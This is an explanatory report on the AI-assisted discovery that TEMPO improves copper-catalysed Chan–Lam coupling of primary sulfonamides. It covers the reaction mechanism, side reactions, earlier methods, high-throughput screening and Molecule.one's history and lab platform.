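# The OpenAI and Molecule.one AI chemist and the Chan–Lam coupling of primary sulfonamides

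## Chan–Lam coupling and how its success is measured

In June 2026 OpenAI and the Polish startup Molecule.one reported that an AI model had improved a difficult version of Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-mediated reaction that chemists use to build drug-like molecules. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, worked with Molecule.one's chemistry agent Maria, which directs an automated laboratory. It suggested adding TEMPO, a stable organic radical that acts as a mild oxidant. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) announced the result, and *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, presents the data. In a screen of 10,080 tiny reactions, the best conditions with TEMPO gave a mean estimated yield of 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without it. TEMPO also improved 11 of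 the 14 combinations that chemists repeated by hand.

### Carbon–nitrogen bonds and sulfonamides in medicines

Carbon–nitrogen bonds are common in marketed drugs, and the reactions that form them are among the most widely used in pharmaceutical research, according to *Mechanistic Development and Recent Applications of the Chan–Lam Amination*, a 2019 review by West, Fyfe and colleagues. Drug projects need many related molecules because chemists take a promising structure, change one part at a time and test each variant. A team at GlaxoSmithKline, for instance, used Chan–Lam coupling to attach different rings to the same type of core.

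Synthesis often limits this work because, as OpenAI notes, scientists can only test molecules they can make or obtain. When a coupling fails for one variant, chemists either drop the molecule or spend time on another route. They therefore have good reason to prefer a reaction that gives some product with almost any pair of starting materials over one that gives an excellent yield with only a few. Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model*, describe the ideal as a single set of conditions that can guarantee "enough" product.

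The sulfonamide group consists of a sulfur atom bonded to two oxygen atoms and one nitrogen atom. In a primary sulfonamide, the nitrogen also carries two hydrogen atoms, giving the formula SO2NH2. The first sulfonamide drug, the antibacterial Prontosil, contains this primary group. So do acetazolamide for epilepsy, hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure, celecoxib for arthritis and methazolamide for glaucoma (Davies, Tilby and colleagues, 2020, *Primary Sulfonamide Synthesis Using the Sulfinylamine Reagent*). Sixteen of the 200 best-selling small-molecule drugs of 2018 contained a sulfonamide group, primary or otherwise.

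Chan–Lam coupling replaces one of the two hydrogens on a primary sulfonamide's nitrogen with an aromatic ring, such as benzene or pyridine. The product is an N-arylsulfonamide, another structure found in several approved drugs. Chemists have long made these compounds from an aniline (a ring that already carries nitrogen) and a sulfonyl chloride. Gandhi and colleagues note that water destroys sulfonyl chlorides, anilines with electron-poor rings react slowly, and both types of starting material may damage DNA. With Chan–Lam coupling, a chemist can keep the same sulfonamide and vary the ring by choosing a different boronic acid.

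### The copper cycle

Dominic Chan and Patrick Lam developed the reaction at DuPont, and the first papers appeared in 1998. In the classic recipe, the chemist stirs a nitrogen compound with a boronic acid, copper(II) acetate and a weak base at room temperature, in air, for one to three days. The boronic acid supplies the ring. One of the ring's carbon atoms is bonded to a boron atom that carries two OH groups, and this carbon–boron bond breaks during the reaction.

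Chan–Lam coupling needs an oxidant because both partners are electron-rich (nucleophiles, in chemists' terms). Forming a bond between them leaves two extra electrons, which pass first to copper and then to oxygen. The better-known palladium couplings don't need an oxidant because they join an electron-rich nitrogen compound to an electron-poor partner, a ring that carries a halogen atom, so the electrons balance.

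The Roman numeral after copper shows how many electrons the atom has lost relative to the metal. With that notation the accepted cycle runs as follows:

1. **Binding.** Copper(II) acetate comes as pairs of copper atoms with acetate bridges between them. The nitrogen partner breaks up the pair and binds to a single copper(II) atom.
2. **Ring transfer.** The boronic acid attaches to this complex, the ring moves from boron to copper, and the boron departs as boric acid. Chemists call the step transmetalation.
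3. **Oxidation to copper(III).** A second copper(II) atom takes one electron from the first. The first becomes copper(III), the second copper(I).
4. **Bond formation.** The ring and the nitrogen, now neighbors on the copper(III) atom, bond to each other and leave as the product. The copper keeps two electrons and becomes copper(I).
5. **Reoxidation.** Oxygen, usually from the air, converts the copper(I) back to copper(II), which can start again.

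Each molecule of product thus turns two copper(II) atoms into copper(I). The best TEMPO conditions use 20 copper atoms for every 100 sulfonamide molecules. Without reoxidation, the copper(II) would run out after 10 molecules of product, so any yield above 10% depends on step 5. Air is by far the most common oxidant, but chemists have also used pure oxygen, peroxides, pyridine N-oxide and, occasionally, TEMPO.

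The evidence supports the cycle's general outline but is weak for some steps. Shannon Stahl's group found that a closely related reaction, which forms carbon–oxygen bonds, consumes two copper(II) atoms for each molecule of the boron compound, as step 3 requires. In *Spectroscopic studies of the Chan-Lam amination* (2017), Vantourout, Miras and colleagues reported ions with the right masses for the complexes just before and just after ring transfer. They did not detect the copper(III) complex and relied on computer modeling for the bond-forming step, but they called their account complete. Two years later, West and colleagues, including two of the same chemists, wrote that a complete description "remains elusive". The main experiments in the 2017 study also used piperidine and aniline, ordinary amines whose nitrogen is more reactive than a sulfonamide's, so applying every detail of the cycle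 to primary sulfonamides requires some extrapolation.

### Side reactions

Most side reactions in a Chan–Lam coupling involve the boronic acid. In oxidative deboronation, an OH group replaces the boron, turning the boronic acid into a phenol, which is useless for the intended coupling. The phenol can then undergo Chan–Lam coupling at its O–H bond with a second molecule of boronic acid, forming a diaryl ether, which has two aromatic rings joined by an oxygen atom. This process, sometimes called "oxidative homocoupling", uses up two molecules of boronic acid for each molecule of ether.

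Two other side reactions use up the boronic acid without adding oxygen to the ring. In protodeboronation, a hydrogen atom replaces the boron, while in reductive homocoupling, two rings join directly to each other. Homocoupling needs only mild conditions. *Copper-Catalyzed Homocoupling of Boronic Acids* (2022) describes it at room temperature with potassium carbonate, the same weak base that Molecule.one used in its best conditions. Still, it tends to be a minor loss. Vantourout and colleagues saw it only when they kept water out very strictly, and then with a yield of just 6%.

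Side reactions can consume much of the boronic acid even when the coupling gives a high yield. In one run, with two molecules of boronic acid for each molecule of piperidine, the yield of the desired product was 97%, but side reactions consumed about half of the boronic acid, mainly through protodeboronation. Chemists usually compensate by using an excess of boronic acid, typically 1.5 to 3 molecules per molecule of the nitrogen partner. Molecule.one's standard ratio was 1.29, which leaves too little for a full yield once side reactions consume more than about 22% of the boronic acid.

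The source of the phenol affects the choice of oxidant. Lam used isotope labels to trace its oxygen to water in the mixture, and drying agents reduce the problem. The copper's oxidation state also matters. When Vantourout and colleagues mixed a boronic acid with copper(I) acetate and no nitrogen partner, 40% of the acid became phenol within an hour, compared with 9% with copper(II) acetate. They concluded that when reoxidation is slow, copper(I) lasts long enough to destroy the boronic acid. But reoxidation by air may produce peroxides and similar species that attack the carbon–boron bond, as Rzymkowski and colleagues point out. An added oxidant could therefore help by shortening the life of copper(I) or do harm by attacking the boronic acid directly.

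### Why primary sulfonamides are difficult

A nitrogen atom bonds to copper through an unshared pair of electrons. In a sulfonamide, the neighboring SO2 group pulls electron density away from the nitrogen, so it binds copper weakly. This probably affects more than one step of the cycle, because the nitrogen compound does more than become part of the product. In experiments by Vantourout and colleagues, piperidine, a strong electron donor, readily broke up the copper acetate pairs. Aniline, a weaker donor, matched it only at more than ten times the concentration, and copper(I) also returned to copper(II) more slowly with aniline. A base can partly compensate for a sulfonamide's weak binding by removing a proton from the nitrogen, which leaves it negatively charged and more reactive, but the base must then be chosen carefully too.

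The second hydrogen creates a separate problem because the nitrogen still has an N–H bond after one coupling, so the product can react with another boronic acid and gain a second ring. This double arylation consumes both the desired product and more boronic acid. In a screen of primary sulfonamides by Gandhi and colleagues, 10% of the reactions gave the doubly arylated compound in more than 10% yield. Low reactivity was more common, with about 28% of the reactions giving the desired product in less than 10% yield. They found only 19 earlier examples of primary sulfonamides in Chan–Lam couplings, spread over 18 papers and patents.

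*Recent advances in electrochemical copper catalysis for modern organic synthesis* (2025) describes boronic acids with electron-poor rings as typically challenging because they react slowly. Gandhi and colleagues saw no clear effect of this kind on yields, but their main screen compared only two boronic acids. No one can yet use the structures of two partners to reliably predict how well they will couple.

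### Equivalents, mol% and yield

Chemical recipes give amounts as numbers of molecules, because molecules of different compounds have different weights. The screens are measured in micromoles (µmol), each about 6 × 10^17 molecules. The amount of every other ingredient is given relative to the sulfonamide. One equivalent is one molecule per sulfonamide molecule, and mol% is the same ratio as a percentage. The table shows the contents of one well under the best TEMPO conditions, as given in the supporting information to the TEMPO preprint.

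| Ingredient | Amount (µmol) | Equivalents | mol% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary sulfonamide | 0.4 | 1 | 100 |
| Boronic acid | 0.516 | 1.29 | 129 |
| Copper(II) acetate | 0.08 | 0.2 | 20 |
| TEMPO | 0.8 | 2 | 200 |
| Potassium carbonate (base) | 0.8 | 2 | 200 |

The yield is the share of the sulfonamide that ends up as the desired product. If this well produces 0.1 µmol of the singly arylated compound, the yield is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. The other 75% of the sulfonamide either never reacted or was lost to by-products, so a chemist cannot tell from a low yield alone what went wrong.

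Molecule.one used high-throughput experimentation, in which a laboratory runs many tiny reactions side by side and a robot measures out the liquids. The reactions took place in plastic plates with 96 wells. Each well held 28.6 µL of liquid, less than a drop of water, with about a tenth of a milligram of sulfonamide. Once filled, the plates were shaken at 60 °C for 18 hours. Twelve sulfonamides and eight boronic acids make 96 substrate pairs, one for each well on a plate, so a chemist can try one recipe on a wide range of molecules with very little material. The staff sealed the plates under air, so even the control reactions without an added oxidant had some oxygen.

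A result from a plate does not always carry over to a flask. Solids, liquids and air mix differently at the two scales. Gandhi and colleagues had to adjust their conditions when they moved from plates to larger reactions, which they ran under pure oxygen.

Purifying and weighing the product of every well is impractical, so yields in such a screen are measured indirectly. Molecule.one separated each mixture by liquid chromatography, measured how much light the product absorbed, and compared the signal with that of a known amount of caffeine. Molecules differ in how strongly they absorb light, so this comparison must be corrected. Gandhi and colleagues determined the correction by making 64 reference compounds. Rzymkowski and colleagues instead calculated each product's absorption by computer. They kept the details of the calculation confidential but offered to share them privately on request.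 An error in a product's predicted absorption would shift its estimated yield by the same factor with and without TEMPO, so comparisons within one substrate pair are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

Two figures summarize the 96 yields for each recipe in the preprint: the mean and the hit rate, which is the share of reactions with an estimated yield above 30%. The same rise in the mean can come with very different changes in the hit rate. If one pair in ten goes from 0 to 90% while the rest stay at 10%, the mean rises by nine points and the hit rate by ten. If all ten pairs go from 25% to 34%, the mean again rises by nine points, but the hit rate goes from zero to 100%. The hit rate is closer to what a medicinal chemist wants to know, which is how many of the planned molecules will form in a useful amount. But it depends heavily on the chosen threshold and on absolute yields,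 which the screen can only estimate.

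## What chemists had tried by early 2026

### From stoichiometric copper to TEMPO

Three back-to-back papers in *Tetrahedron Letters* introduced the reaction in 1998. The first came from Chan's group, which had been using bismuth compounds to attach aromatic rings to nitrogen. The group found that boronic acids, which are easier to buy and make, worked equally well. Chan, Monaco and colleagues (1998) already included sulfonamides among their starting materials, along with amines, anilines, amides, ureas and phenols. The sulfonamide example that West and colleagues reproduce in their review gave a 72% yield, compared with 90% for an aniline and 17% for an amide. The drawback was that the reaction needed one to two equivalents of copper(II) acetate.

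David Evans's group at Harvard wrote the second paper. Evans had learned of the reaction from Chan's poster at a symposium, according to *Copper-Promoted Carbon-Heteroatom Bond Cross-Coupling with Boronic Acids and Derivatives* (2010), a review by Qiao and Lam, and wanted a way to make the diaryl ethers in the antibiotic vancomycin. The yield of his group's carbon–oxygen coupling fell when they replaced air with argon, which was early evidence about the oxidant. The third paper, *New aryl/heteroaryl C-N bond cross-coupling reactions* (Lam, Clark and colleagues, 1998), extended the method to nitrogen-containing rings such as imidazole and pyrazole, again in open air.

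With two equivalents of copper(II), a coupling can in principle finish without any other oxidant. The choice of oxidant matters much more when chemists use only a small fraction of an equivalent. Vincent, Clark and colleagues in Lam's group (2001) reported two systems that needed only catalytic copper acetate, one with TEMPO in air and the other with oxygen, in *Copper-catalyzed general CN and CO bond cross-coupling with arylboronic acid*.

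According to Rzymkowski and colleagues, TEMPO only occasionally did better than oxygen in that study, and the comparison covered just a few examples from each class of nitrogen compound. It could easily have missed a benefit specific to one class. Oxygen may also have been harder to beat in that study than in Molecule.one's 2026 work. The 2001 abstract contrasts TEMPO "in air" with a system that used O2, which suggests pure oxygen, whereas Molecule.one's control reactions had only the air sealed into the plate.

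Lam's group probably tried at least a few sulfonamides. *Synthesis of N-Arylsulfonamides* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) says in its short history of the field that the 2001 conditions worked only for a limited range of sulfonamides.

After 2001 most chemists used air as the oxidant. Air is free and leaves no spent reagent to remove from the product. Stahl's group later measured how much gas a related coupling took up and confirmed that oxygen drives the catalytic reaction. West and colleagues acknowledged that solid oxidants such as TEMPO may help in certain cases, but objected to the added cost and complexity. They also had reservations about pure oxygen because it makes experiments riskier, especially on an industrial scale.

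### What TEMPO is and does

TEMPO (2,2,6,6-tetramethylpiperidinyloxyl) has a six-membered ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, with an oxygen atom attached to the nitrogen. It is a type of radical called an aminoxyl or nitroxyl. A radical has an unpaired electron, and most radicals react within a fraction of a second, often by pairing up with each other. But TEMPO is a solid that can be stored on a shelf. Its unpaired electron is spread over the nitrogen and the oxygen, which makes it less reactive, and four methyl groups on the neighboring carbon atoms crowd the site. The methyl groups also replace hydrogen atoms that the molecule could otherwise lose as it decomposed.

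TEMPO acts as an oxidant by taking up an electron and a proton, together equivalent to a hydrogen atom, to become the hydroxylamine TEMPO-H. The new O–H bond is weak, at about 70 kilocalories per mole. Most C–H bonds in organic molecules are considerably stronger, so TEMPO can't pull hydrogen atoms off them unaided. Chemists consider it a mild oxidant mainly for this reason.

TEMPO and copper together catalyze the Stahl oxidation, which turns primary alcohols into aldehydes. The alcohol first binds to copper(II) through its oxygen. TEMPO then takes a hydrogen atom from the neighboring carbon while the copper takes an electron. The aldehyde leaves, and oxygen from the air converts copper(I) back to copper(II) and TEMPO-H back to TEMPO. Because both catalysts are regenerated, a few mol% of each is enough. *Aerobic oxidation catalysis with stable radicals* (Cao, Dornan and colleagues, 2014)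 explains that industry is interested in such systems because many traditional oxidants are unsafe or polluting in large quantities.

The Stahl oxidation and the Chan–Lam coupling share a step, the return of copper(I) to copper(II). Rzymkowski and colleagues call it remarkable that so few chemists carried TEMPO over from one reaction to the other after 2001. One possible reason is that organic chemists often add TEMPO to stop a reaction, not to help it. TEMPO reacts slowly with most molecules but very quickly with carbon radicals, forming a stable product that chemists can detect. If TEMPO makes a reaction fail, or if this product appears, they take it as evidence that the reaction involves radicals. The test typically uses an equivalent or more of TEMPO, about as much as later helped the sulfonamide coupling. It isn't conclusive, since TEMPO can also interfere by reacting with a metal catalyst.

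### TEMPO and other oxidants after 2001

Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative in a new Chan–Lam method. In 2016 Bao and Tranmer coupled phenylboronic acids by continuously pumping a solution of the reactants and TEMPO over solid copper. In 2025 Li, Han and Zhang used 4-hydroxy-TEMPO as the oxidant to join 2-aminopyridines to boronic acids and close a new ring.

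The review by West and colleagues describes two further trials of TEMPO, both discouraging. Jones and Guy used two equivalents of copper to attach aromatic rings to quinazolinediones, a family of ring-shaped amides. With TEMPO they could reduce the copper to a catalytic amount, but the reaction became less efficient. Eastgate and co-workers, developing an industrial route to dicyclopropylamine, needed to add a cyclopropyl group to a sulfonamide whose nitrogen already carried one. They found TEMPO and potassium permanganate ineffective and settled on nitrogen gas containing 5% oxygen, which is safer than pure oxygen. The process gave a 90% yield on a scale of 60 to 80 kilograms.

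Neither trial falls clearly within the preprint's count, because Jones and Guy used TEMPO only as a variation and Eastgate's team rejected it. A chemist looking for precedents would still have found the Eastgate team's failure with a sulfonamide, but it was weak evidence about the reaction Molecule.one studied. Eastgate's sulfonamide was secondary, with one hydrogen on its nitrogen, and the boronic acid supplied a small saturated ring instead of an aromatic one.

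The most common alternative to air was di-tert-butyl peroxide, which has a bulky group on each side of a weak oxygen–oxygen bond. Four of the six examples that Rzymkowski and colleagues cite attach alkyl groups, which are non-aromatic chains or rings. Donald Watson's group used the peroxide with 10 mol% copper to add alkyl groups to primary amides, which have an NH2 group next to a carbon–oxygen double bond. The group reported yields of 40% to 91% and no double alkylation. This was an encouraging precedent for a weakly reactive NH2 group, but it used a different kind of boronic acid. In 2021 Kim and Lee used the same approach to make tertiary sulfonamides, whose nitrogen has no hydrogen attached.

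Other chemists tried pyridine N-oxide, light-activated catalysts and electric current. In 2021 Walker, Manabe and colleagues ran Chan–Lam couplings without oxygen by adding a redox mediator, a molecule that carries electrons from the copper to an electrode. Their reaction needs electrodes and a power supply, while a solid like TEMPO can be added to an ordinary vial.

An oxidant may also help at another step in the cycle, the oxidation of copper(II) to copper(III). Boronic acids with electron-poor rings couple poorly because this step is difficult when the copper carries such a ring, according to Vijayan, Rao and Lam (2021), in *Advances in Carbon–Element Bond Construction under Chan–Lam Cross-Coupling Conditions*. Schaper's group had reached the same explanation for its own copper complexes in *Chan–Evans–Lam Couplings with Copper Iminoarylsulfonate Complexes*. A light-driven catalyst only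 partly solved the problem, and extra copper acetate, acting as an oxidant, worked better. Chemists therefore had reason to expect that the right oxidant would help most with electron-poor boronic acids. But this step takes a stronger oxidant than restoring copper(II) from copper(I), so TEMPO was not an obvious choice for it.

### Earlier recipes for sulfonamides

In most work on sulfonamides, chemists changed the copper, the base or the solvent, but not the oxidant. The table compares five published recipes for primary sulfonamides with one that Allan Watson's group developed for a related class of compounds.

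| Group | Copper (mol%) | Base | Solvent and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, 1998 | 100–200 | Triethylamine or pyridine | Dichloromethane, room temperature |
| Liu, 2009 | 20 | Potassium carbonate | Isopropanol, 90 °C |
| Nasrollahzadeh, 2014 | 20 | Potassium carbonate | Water, boiling |
| Allan Watson, 2018 | 50–60 | Varies with the boron partner | Acetonitrile, 10 °C to room temperature |
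| Xu, 2019 | 40 | Triethylamine | Dioxane, room temperature |
| Doyle, 2025 | 20 | Potassium tert-butoxide | Ethanol with some water, 60 °C |

None of these recipes uses an added oxidant other than oxygen, but each has limits. Nasrollahzadeh's method fails with boronic acids that carry a group right next to the boron. Xu's group worked with sulfonamides that also contain an aniline nitrogen, and could attach the new ring to either nitrogen. Copper(I) chloride and triethylamine favored the sulfonamide, with yields of 45% to 84%, while a different copper salt, base and solvent favored the aniline. Small changes in a recipe can decide which nitrogen reacts, which helps explain why results with one molecule have been poor predictors of results with the next. In a drug project aimed at the enzyme PTP1B, chemists used two equivalents of copper on a primary sulfonamide and got yields of only 30%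 to 38%.

Some groups avoided the problem by changing the nitrogen partner. In 2014 Kim's group used sulfonyl azides, which need careful handling because they don't store well. Ouyang and colleagues used chloramine-T, the salt of a sulfonamide with a chlorine atom on its nitrogen. They believe the nitrogen–chlorine bond oxidizes the copper, which would make chloramine-T both a starting material and an oxidant. The reaction ran at room temperature in an open flask with 5 mol% copper, and its best yield was 73%. It is more limited than a direct coupling because it requires the chlorinated compound, and versions with an alkyl group on the sulfur didn't work.

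Allan Watson's group at St Andrews, which had done much of the research on the copper cycle, took a more mechanistic approach. It started from N-arylsulfonamides, the products of a first coupling. The group reasoned that copper acetate was part of the problem, because a weak electron donor such as a sulfonamide does not easily break up its paired copper atoms. It switched to Cu(MeCN)4PF6, a copper(I) salt in which acetonitrile molecules surround a single, positively charged copper atom. The hexafluorophosphate counterion binds copper very weakly, which leaves room for the sulfonamide. For boronic acids, the group chose the base N-methylpiperidine, which should produce more of the negatively charged sulfonamide and so speed up the reoxidation of copper(I).

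The method gave good to excellent yields, and the group used it to make 15 grams of an intermediate for GSK8175, an antiviral drug candidate, in 63% yield. It is inherently less suited to primary sulfonamides, because the first coupling produces an N-arylsulfonamide, and a catalyst that converts those well will tend to add a second ring.

### The Gandhi–Doyle study

Abigail Doyle's group at Princeton and later UCLA, together with chemists at Johnson & Johnson, looked for conditions that add only one ring and work for most primary sulfonamides. Gandhi and colleagues published the study in January 2025, with data from 3,904 reactions. Rzymkowski and colleagues took the baseline conditions for their TEMPO work from it.

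Doyle's team began by choosing test molecules. They computed structural features for Johnson & Johnson's in-house collection of primary sulfonamides and for 3,547 commercial ones, then drew a map that placed similar molecules close together. Chemists had already used twelve sulfonamides from the in-house collection in Chan–Lam couplings, two alkyl and ten simple aromatic, and all twelve fell in one corner of the map. The team then sorted the in-house collection into six clusters and picked representatives from each, roughly in proportion to the cluster's size. This gave them 22 sulfonamides for developing the method and another 22 for testing it.

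The main screen combined two boronic acids, four copper sources, four solvents and six base options, including no base, in 3,072 reactions, each run three times. The solvent 1,2-dichloroethane worked best, and with potassium carbonate or potassium phosphate it gave high yields of the singly arylated product for all 22 sulfonamides. Because the base had a large effect, the team tried 15 more bases in another 480 reactions, and cesium fluoride and potassium tert-butoxide stood out.

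For larger reactions, the best recipe was 20 mol% copper acetate, two equivalents of potassium tert-butoxide and ten equivalents of water in ethanol, at 60 °C under oxygen. The team saw no Chan–Lam coupling of the ethanol, although alcohols can undergo it. The base turns some of the ethanol into ethoxide, which attaches to the boron in the boronic acid. When the chemists made this boron compound separately and used it in place of the boronic acid, they got the same yield, so it probably takes part in the reaction.

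On two sulfonamides, one alkyl and one aromatic, the recipe gave higher yields and less double arylation than conditions from seven earlier papers. Watson's conditions came closest in yield but often caused double arylation. Supplying pure oxygen to Watson's reaction generally raised the yield slightly but also increased double arylation.

The team also used the coupling as the last step in a synthesis of ODM-203, an experimental cancer drug, with yields of 58% on a very small scale and 50% on a scale 20 times larger. They used four molecules of sulfonamide for each molecule of the boron compound, whereas the boron compound is usually the one in excess. This is practical only when the sulfonamide is cheap, as it was here.

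Even so, the conditions that worked best overall were not the highest-yielding ones for 16 of the 22 sulfonamides in the development set. Sulfonamides with electron-withdrawing groups or basic nitrogen-containing rings did better on average than the rest. Esters and some other sensitive groups reacted with the strong base, so for these molecules the team went back to potassium carbonate in dichloroethane, although this gave up to 28% doubly arylated product. One sulfonamide gave only a trace of product under either recipe.

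### Predicting the conditions

Because the best conditions varied so much, Gandhi and colleagues trained a neural network to recommend them. For a given sulfonamide, it predicts the yield of every recipe in the screen. Its inputs are labels for the ingredients and chemical descriptors, such as the charge on particular atoms and the energy needed to remove a proton from the nitrogen.

The team cared more about ranking recipes than about predicting exact yields. To score the network on one sulfonamide, they took all the recipes predicted to yield within five percentage points of the best and looked up how these had performed in the laboratory. A score of 90 means that the recommended recipes did better, on average, than 90% of those tested on that molecule. The table compares the network's scores with those of a simpler network that received only the labels.

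| Test | With chemical descriptors | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly withheld fifth of the data | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| One sulfonamide withheld at a time | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| 22 new sulfonamides | 75.2 | 77.3 |

The last row is closest to how a medicinal chemist would use the tool, and the descriptors didn't improve the results there. The simpler network has no information about a new sulfonamide, so with the same boronic acid it must recommend the same recipes for every one. Its score of 77.3 therefore reflects what a chemist could achieve by picking recipes that usually work. Gandhi and colleagues argue that the full network still captures trends for individual molecules better. In their two examples, the general recipe had yielded 0% and 18%, and the network suggested conditions that gave more than 60%. Those improvements are useful, but the average over 22 molecules shows no advantage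 for the full network, and two examples aren't enough to establish one.

The network also couldn't recommend conditions outside the screen, which used air as the oxidant on every plate. The team's potassium carbonate recipe for sensitive molecules used the same copper salt, amounts of copper and base, and temperature as Molecule.one's best TEMPO conditions. It differed in solvent, reaction time and oxidant, using pure oxygen instead of TEMPO with air.

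By early 2026, chemists had tested TEMPO on small numbers of molecules from several classes, and a wide range of primary sulfonamides with oxygen alone. Rzymkowski and colleagues found no earlier study that compared TEMPO with air across a diverse set of primary sulfonamides. TEMPO's effect on the side reactions was even less certain because, as West and colleagues complained in 2019, almost no one who developed a new Chan–Lam method reported what happened to the boronic acid that did not end up in the product.

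## Molecule.one and its AI-directed laboratory

Molecule.one sold software for several years before it had a laboratory. Its founders built one after concluding that a model could not learn from published chemistry which reactions would fail. By late 2025 the lab was running 12,000 tiny reactions a week. At that rate, the whole TEMPO screen would take about six days.

### The founders and their first product

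Piotr Byrski, the chief executive, and Paweł Włodarczyk-Pruszyński met in high school, according to Sunfish Partners' *Announcing our investment in Molecule.one, which offers AI-powered synthesis design for chemists*. Both trained as doctors in Warsaw. Byrski told itkey.media that they saw patients waiting too long for the right treatment and came to think faster synthesis could speed up the drug industry.

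Accounts of the founding year differ. itkey.media and *Discover Top Biotechnology Partners From Poland*, a catalogue from the Polish trade agency PAIH, put it in late 2016. *The race to build the AI scientist*, from the Polish news site XYZ, gives 2018 and counts Stanisław Jastrzębski as a third founder. The later date is probably when he joined. According to Dmytro Syzov's *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, someone in Byrski's network introduced Jastrzębski to the other two founders, and the three began working together in 2018. Jastrzębski, a machine-learning researcher, became chief scientific officer. The company presented itself to the public in 2019 at Startup Battlefield, TechCrunch's startup contest in San Francisco.

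Molecule.one's first product planned syntheses. A chemist enters a molecule, possibly one nobody has made, and the program works backward from it, a method called retrosynthesis. It looks for a bond that a known reaction could form, splits the molecule there into simpler ones, and repeats this on each piece until it reaches compounds that suppliers sell. For an N-arylsulfonamide, such a program could cut either the bond between the nitrogen and the aryl ring, which leads back to a primary sulfonamide and a boronic acid, or the bond between the nitrogen and the sulfur, which leads back to an aniline and a sulfonyl chloride.

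Molecule.one's program searched for many routes to the same molecule and took the price of the starting materials into account. Byrski called its cost figures rough estimates, because the real cost usually depends on the yield of each step. Poor predictions also compound along a route. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole route will work only about one time in three.

Customers usually paid per user. According to an older Molecule.one page, the company had worked with six of the world's largest biopharmaceutical companies. PAIH's catalogue also lists RetroSAS, which scored how hard a molecule would be to make, and CouplingM1, which recommended reaction conditions. CouplingM1 addressed the same kind of problem as the neural network that Gandhi and colleagues later trained for sulfonamides.

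The American fund Atmos Ventures led a seed round of $4.6 million, and the investors included Sebastian Guth, then president of Bayer Pharmaceuticals Americas. StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Molecule.one raising $5M in May 2021* gives $5 million, perhaps because it includes an earlier round, as the company's own figure of $5 million does. By mid-2026 Molecule.one had raised about 40 million złoty (€9.4 million) from investors and grants, according to XYZ.

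### Why the company wanted its own data

Most planning programs learn from the literature which reactions work on which molecules. Chemists rarely publish failures, so a model trained this way has little basis for predicting that a reaction will fail. In *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (2025), Molecule.one argues that synthetic chemistry has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had collected known protein structures long before AlphaFold learned from them.

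In 2022 the company opened a laboratory in Dziekanów Leśny, near Warsaw, to produce such a collection. It also kept using published data, and in August 2023 it agreed to develop synthesis-planning tools with CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that catalogues the chemical literature. CAS (2023), in *CAS and Molecule.one announce a strategic collaboration to accelerate drug discovery*, describes a plan to combine its collection of reactions with Molecule.one's models. A later company profile, *About Molecule One*, says that the company trained its route planner on CAS data and added results from its own laboratory, which was then running more than 5,000 reactions a week.

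To keep costs down, the company bought simple robots, such as those made by Opentrons, and modified some of its equipment. Most reactions took place in 96-well plates, in volumes of 10 to 100 µL. Gandhi and colleagues ran many recipes on 22 sulfonamides, whereas Molecule.one ran only a few on a very wide range of starting materials. By its own estimate, the range was about 100 times wider than in other high-throughput studies of the time. This breadth suits a model that must make predictions about unfamiliar molecules, but it is less useful for learning how to improve a reaction. For the TEMPO work, the laboratory had to do roughly the reverse, testing many recipes on the same 96 substrate pairs.

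Analyzing the results was harder than the company expected. Each well may contain a product that nobody has made before, along with leftover starting material and by-products. Commercial software could not reliably pick out the right signal, so the company trained its own models to identify the signals and estimate yields.

The company's main evidence that its approach works is a test on 100 Suzuki couplings, palladium-catalyzed reactions that join two carbon atoms and, like Chan–Lam couplings, use boronic acids. Three chemists with PhDs predicted which reactions would give a yield above 10%. Of the reactions they ranked in the top half, 60% succeeded, compared with 87.1% for the company's model and 50% for random picks. None of the starting materials appeared in the model's training data, which makes the test more demanding. But the model was trained on the company's own experiments, so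 it may have learned patterns specific to that laboratory's recipes and measurements as well as general chemistry. The chemists had no comparable experience. One hundred reactions of a single type is also a small sample on which to base the company's claim of "superhuman reactivity patterns".

After that test, Molecule.one began making molecules for customers as well as selling them software. It says 90% of the reactions its models planned for one large biotech project succeeded, but it does not name the client.

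### Maria AI, Maria Lab and Maria Data

The company named its platform after Maria Skłodowska-Curie. On its homepage, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, it divides the platform into an AI agent, a laboratory and a data set.

**Maria AI**, Molecule.one's agent, uses language models to plan a task and calls on other tools to carry it out. The newsletter igneousbio, in *TechBio Spotlight*, earlier described it as a language-model assistant for medicinal chemists that might one day control a laboratory. According to Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships*, it now proposes reactions in response to a prompt, directs the laboratory, analyzes the results and recommends the next round. In the TEMPO project, it turned GPT-5.4's ideas into plate experiments. Outsiders know little about how the agent works. The papers on the company's homepage cover other subjects, such as route planning, the prediction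 of reaction outcomes and the search for drug candidates.

**Maria Lab** is Molecule.one's laboratory near Warsaw. Its procedures are the best-documented part of the platform. The supporting information to the TEMPO preprint gives the amounts in each well, temperature, reaction time and method of analysis in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the reactions. The claims about speed and automation come only from the company and don't entirely agree. In October 2025 it said its choices allowed about 10 times as many reactions as comparable efforts on the same budget. Byrski likewise told XYZ that the number was an order of magnitude higher than in a traditional laboratory run by people. *Research Partnerships* puts the advantage over a conventional laboratory at 100 times.

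The same page calls the facility a "dark" lab, meaning it can run with nobody in it, but that seems too strong. Aleksander Szkółka, one of the company's chemists, said in the October 2025 post that "we routinely set up more reactions in a single day" than he had previously set up in five years, which suggests that people still did part of the setup. Byrski told XYZ that AI is the main operator and people have a supporting role, which fits the evidence better.

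The laboratory had run at 12,000 reactions a week for only a month when the company announced that figure. Over the preceding 12 months it had run more than 200,000 reactions, an average of roughly 4,000 a week. Even at that lower rate, the TEMPO project's two campaigns of about 5,000 reactions each would have taken only two and a half weeks in all.

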